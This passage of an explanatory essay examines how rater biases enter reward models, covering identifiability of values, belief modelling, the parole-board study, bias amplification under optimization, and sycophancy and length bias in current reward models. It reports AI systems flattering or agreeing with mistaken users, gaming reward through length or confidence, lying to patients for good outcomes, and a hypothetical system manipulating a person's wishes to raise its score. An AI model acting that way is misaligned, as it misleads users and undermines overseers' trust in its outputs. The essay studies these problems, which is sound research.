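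The first, second and fourth steps are proven, provided the programming language is reasonable, unlike one designed to express the true explanation in a single character. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The fourth is a serious problem even without the third, because it means simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

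People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as reasonable, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. For example, we assume that someone who loses a chess game was trying to win. But people only partly share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk.

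### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Reward models already contain a normative assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters usually choose the response they value more and their mistakes are random, so a consistent tendency can't be a mistake. A reward model trained on our rater's choices therefore treats her reaction to length as a value, even if nobody intended that.

Researchers can instead include specific biases in the planner. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares three ways to infer the goals of simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness or optimism. The first assumes a fixed amount of random error, the second estimates that amount from the data, and the third uses the true bias. The researchers could use the true bias only because they had programmed it.

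If we know someone's bias, we can learn more about their preferences from their behaviour than we could from a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who has to move near a dangerous hole, with two rewards of different sizes within reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

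*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores another approach, which is to learn the planner from data. This also needs assumptions, for example that people are nearly rational, or that we know what they want on some tasks. A developer could ask our rater to judge only whether sums are correct, measure how much length affects her scores, and subtract the same effect from her essay scores. But length may affect her essay scores differently, and she may have good reasons to care about length in essays.

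Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one hand could beat hers, and Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice stays in. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to please Bob and be letting him win because his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, it would be more likely that she wants the money.

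With a computer program, we could look at the code, though we would still have to trust that a variable called "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. The nearest equivalent for a rater is an interview, such as those with the three psychiatrists who graded chatbot answers, but people can be wrong about their own reasons.

### Modelling what the rater believed

Some biased judgments come from sound values and mistaken beliefs. In an early experiment, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand had grasped it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as approval of what the evaluator believed had happened. The AI would then learn to grasp the ball rather than to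 put the hand in front of it.

Suppose the evaluator cares about a few features of the AI's output. Let wᵢ be how much she values feature i, bᵢ how much of it she believes is present, and tᵢ how much is truly present. Then

score she gives = Σ wᵢbᵢ

score she would give if she saw everything = Σ wᵢtᵢ

A developer who knows the rater's scores and beliefs can solve the first equation for the weights and then put them into the second.

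Lang and Forré illustrate this with a reviewer who judges code on four features. The table shows how much of each feature she believes is present. To calculate scores, I assumed her weights are −5 for vulnerabilities, −2 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
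| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The developer doesn't know the reviewer's weights but can infer from D that validity is worth 3. A then implies a weight of −2 for syntax errors, B implies 1 for simplicity, and C is consistent with both. But D also contains a vulnerability that the reviewer missed. She never believed she saw one, so her scores are compatible with any weight for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. A system trained on a wrong guess about that weight could learn to add vulnerabilities.

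Now suppose she gives −2 to a fifth piece of code, E, which is valid but has a vulnerability she notices. The weight for vulnerabilities must be −5. The developer can then correct D's score from 3 to −2, even though the rater still hasn't noticed the vulnerability in D.

In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater has believed she saw. She can miss some problems as long as she sometimes notices each kind. Other knowledge can also fill a gap. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories, and the developer knows in advance that she likes scary stories exactly as much as she dislikes moral lessons, so the developer can work out one weight from the other.

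This condition would fail for our rater if she always believed longer answers were more detailed, because we could not tell from her scores whether she valued length or detail. To separate the two, we would also need her to judge some long answers that she recognised as lacking detail.

Lang and Forré assume that a rater's errors are all in her beliefs and that the weights are her true values. Their method could correct the ratings of someone who mistakes repetition for detail. But if a grant reviewer marks down proposals from a rival school of thought, and "rival school" is one of the features, the method will record the hostility as a value.

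The developer also needs to know what the rater believed about each output. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a language model to read each output as a typical human rater would, then finding the weights that turn the model's internal representation into the rater's scores. The developer would then remove the prompt and apply the same weights to the model's new representation. An earlier, less capable version of the model could also stand in for the rater, because it might miss the same things the rater does. The proposal is untested, and Lang and Forré note that a model can imitate people's writing without representing the world as they do.

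### Four practical tests

The most direct test for bias changes one feature and keeps everything else the same. A researcher could pad a short answer with repetition and show each version to a random half of the raters. If the padded version scores higher, length itself affects the scores. But rewriting an answer may also change its tone or clarity. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, have a language model rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewritten versions, so side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

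A test like this can show that a feature influences the scores, but someone still has to explain why it should not count. The law rules out race as a factor in sentencing, but no such rule covers length, and a beginner might find some repetition helpful.

Showing raters the same case twice measures how much their scores vary between occasions, but it can't reveal a consistent bias, because a rater who always scores short answers low will look reliable. Repetition is more useful if the researcher changes something irrelevant between sessions, such as the time of day or the case shown just before.

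Researchers can also ask the rater to reconsider. They might show her the short and padded answers side by side, point out that they contain the same facts, and ask whether she stands by her scores. If she changes them, the first scores were probably mistakes by her own standard, though she may also have given in to an argument. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to their puzzle, some participants changed their minds about what was rational. A fairer procedure would give raters the arguments on both sides, vary which comes first, and accept a correction only if it doesn't depend on the order.

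Where a criterion exists, researchers can check whether the suspicious influence makes judgments more accurate. If longer answers to medical questions are more often correct, length may be a sensible clue for a rater who can't check the facts. Economists used criteria to separate radiologists' skill from their preferences, and Li used one to separate NIH reviewers' favouritism from their better information. But no criterion can show how much extra reading time a more thorough answer is worth.

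### The parole study

A study of Israeli parole boards by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) shows how hard it is to identify an irrelevant influence without repeating the same case. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The chance of a favourable ruling fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to 65 percent after the break (Glöckner, 2016). Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested mental depletion as a cause.

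Different prisoners appeared at different times, so this explanation holds only if the order of cases was unrelated to their strength. According to Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, the judges did not control the order, which depended on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. The order could still have been related to the strength of the cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole.

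Glöckner used a simulation to show that scheduling could produce much of the pattern, because favourable rulings take longer. A judge with six minutes left before lunch may hear a case that looks like a quick refusal and leave a longer one until afterwards. The last cases before the break would mostly be refused, and more of the first cases after it would succeed.

Comparing cases by their position in the session can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a favourable ruling takes eight minutes, a refusal takes five, and a session lasts an hour. One session might have five favourable rulings and four refusals, and another twelve refusals. Every case in the tenth, eleventh or twelfth position is then a refusal, even if the judge never becomes harsher during a session.

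Fatigue may still affect parole decisions, but these criticisms mean that the fall from 65 percent to almost zero doesn't measure its effect. US asylum judges have been more lenient before lunch and towards the end of the day, which also counts against a general rule that hungry judges refuse. Randomly assigning parole cases to times of day would be a much better test.

A model trained on the parole rulings would predict well from a case's position in the session, whatever the cause. A developer who assumed the cause was fatigue might raise the predicted chance of parole for late cases. If those prisoners had weaker cases, the correction would make the model worse.

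### Where irrelevant factors matter most

Research on judges also includes an argument that irrelevant factors should matter most where the facts predict the decision least. A judge's mood is unlikely to change her decision when the facts strongly favour one outcome, but even a small influence can decide the case when they leave her almost indifferent.

Suppose a good mood adds 0.5 to the number that the logistic function turns into a probability of asylum. The mood then raises a 50 percent chance to 62 percent, but a 95 percent chance only to 97 percent.

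Some asylum data fit the argument. Judges were 3.7 percentage points more likely to grant asylum after a football team won than after it lost, but the difference almost disappeared when the applicant had a lawyer. A lawyer may give the judge more facts to rely on, though applicants with lawyers may also differ in other ways.

A judge can be hard to predict because she is easily swayed or because she responds to facts missing from the data. Asylum judges with middling grant rates were less predictable than those at the extremes, but they held more hearings per case than judges who rarely granted asylum, which suggests they weren't indifferent to their cases.

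High predictability can also be a warning sign. A model using only information available when an asylum case opened predicted the outcome correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a model using everything known by the end. Some judges may therefore have largely made up their minds before the hearing. Predictability alone doesn't identify biased judges, but it is a reason to test for bias on close cases. For a reward model, close cases are pairs of answers nearly equal in quality.

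### What optimization does to a small bias

A bias that has little effect on ratings can have a large effect on a system trained to earn high ratings. Write a reward model's score as

score = value + bias

where value is what raters would endorse on reflection, and bias is everything else that affects the score. Suppose the two parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.8 and 0.2. If a developer picks answers with high scores, the share of the gain that comes from bias is, on average,

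Var(bias) / (Var(value) + Var(bias)) = 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2

A fifth of the gain is therefore illusory, which may be tolerable. But training also changes the available answers. It may make a chatbot's answers longer or more flattering much more easily than it makes them more accurate. If the range of lengths doubles, the variance of the bias quadruples to 0.8, and half the gain comes from bias.

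The table shows the average result when a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers. A value of 0 represents the average answer before selection.

| | Original range of answers | After bias variance quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen answer | 1.77 | 2.23 |
| Part from value | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Part from bias | 0.35 | 1.12 |

The score rises by about a quarter while the real value of the chosen answer falls by about a fifth. The developer would not notice this by testing the reward model on pairs of the original answers, because its accuracy on those has not changed.

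Sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them too much, may grow in this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some forms of it become stronger after training on human feedback. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), this happens when a chatbot's agreeable answers already tend to earn higher rewards, because training then makes them more common.

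*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* also argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because comparisons can't separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. That is true if the better answer is always the more agreeable one. But developers can ask raters to compare a correct answer that contradicts the user with a wrong one that agrees. If the raters can tell which is correct, their choices show how much agreement matters to them.

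### Flattery and length in current reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewriting method to test four reward models on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had three people judge each of 100 pairs. The models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60 percent of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 40 percent. Some of that disagreement probably comes from close pairs on which three other people would have voted differently.

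People and models also responded to these features in opposite directions. The average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. A reward model can therefore have biases that raters don't share. In the models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. The answers with lists may also have had better content, but a model could learn to reward the format itself.

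People chose the flattering answer about 50 percent of the time, and the reward models did so about as often. But three general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models agree with users who are wrong. For each model, the study used only questions the model had answered correctly without a suggestion, then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user.

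| Reward model | Agreed when user was right (%) | Agreed when user was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96 | 24 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89 | 31 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84 | 43 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 100 | 58 |
| DeBERTa | 60 | 63 |

The first four models all agreed with correct users more often than with mistaken ones, but DeBERTa, an older model, did not. It changed its correct answer 40 percent of the time even when the user supported it, so its 63 percent may reflect instability as well as sycophancy.

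To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems. They paired a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a correct answer of about 480 words. A model with no length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. DeBERTa did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did worse in that case, and sometimes preferred the shorter wrong answer. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

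Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing one direction from the model's internal representation. The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as less agreement with correct users.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with one of these reward models and subtracted points for each token (a word or piece of a word). The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When the model was trained without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed from the starting level.

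Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. That is plausible, because Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. But hedges such as "I'm not sure, but I think" also make an answer longer, so a length penalty would discourage them even if the reward model didn't favor confidence.

Whatever the mechanism, the usual tests would have missed the side effect. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can tell whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far, even if the true quality of those answers is known. To tell these outcomes apart, developers need to look at what the trained system writes and measure several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had been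 reported with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

### Whether to correct judgments

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI. A developer has to decide whether a particular pattern of ratings reflects a bias or a value. Mistaking a bias for a value can produce a system that flatters people, while the opposite mistake replaces the rater's values with the developer's.

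Kazeev and Phan (2026) write in *Position* that people say they want AI to be accurate and honest, but in the moment often reward answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan want developers to correct for this by training AI to meet the stated preference. A system should aim to solve the user's actual problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the law. Users could still choose between legitimate values within those limits. For example, a chatbot could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

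This argument is strongest on questions of fact. If our rater says she wants correct answers but prefers a long wrong one, correcting her score serves her own goal. The argument is weaker where no fact is in dispute, because what people say they want isn't always more genuine than what they choose. Someone may say they want blunt criticism because it sounds admirable, but do better with encouragement.

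Correcting people's biases can also turn into controlling them. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system judged only by results would learn to lie to people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients take it. They therefore make honesty a limit that good results can't override.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme danger, in which a system changes what people want. Suppose a system can earn 10 points by serving someone's present wishes. It could instead manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide. That would be worth 9.5 points by her original wishes, but 100 if her new wishes are the ones that count. Even if the system gives the second possibility only a 1 percent chance, manipulation has the higher expected score:

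0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4

If she is not fully rational, the system has a further reason to take over, because it can pursue her original wishes better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework has no term for self-determination, which most people would say this calculation is missing.

Leaving ratings uncorrected doesn't avoid these problems. A chatbot trained on such ratings can also influence people, by flattering them until they prefer flattery. And the choice of raters, instructions and formula already affects which tendencies count as values.

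### Who decides what counts as a bias

The rater has the best claim to correct her own judgments, if she can see the evidence and is free to keep her original answer. An institution can also set standards for judgments that people make on its behalf. A court can forbid judges to consider race, and a conference can tell reviewers to ignore an author's fame. It is fairer to set such rules before collecting the judgments, because otherwise someone could call any inconvenient pattern a bias.

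Developers have less authority to do this alone, since they may benefit from the result. One of the three psychiatrists gave low scores to answers that did not explicitly remind users they were talking to an AI. A company that found these reminders annoying could call the psychiatrist's scores biased and adjust them. But the psychiatrist had a considered reason for the scores, since users might mistake the chatbot for a professional. Users and others whom the chatbot's mistakes might harm also have an interest in whether the scores are adjusted.

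When developers correct ratings, they can keep the originals and record the standard they applied and the evidence for each change. Raters and outsiders could then challenge a correction, and developers could reverse it if the supposed bias turned out to be a value.
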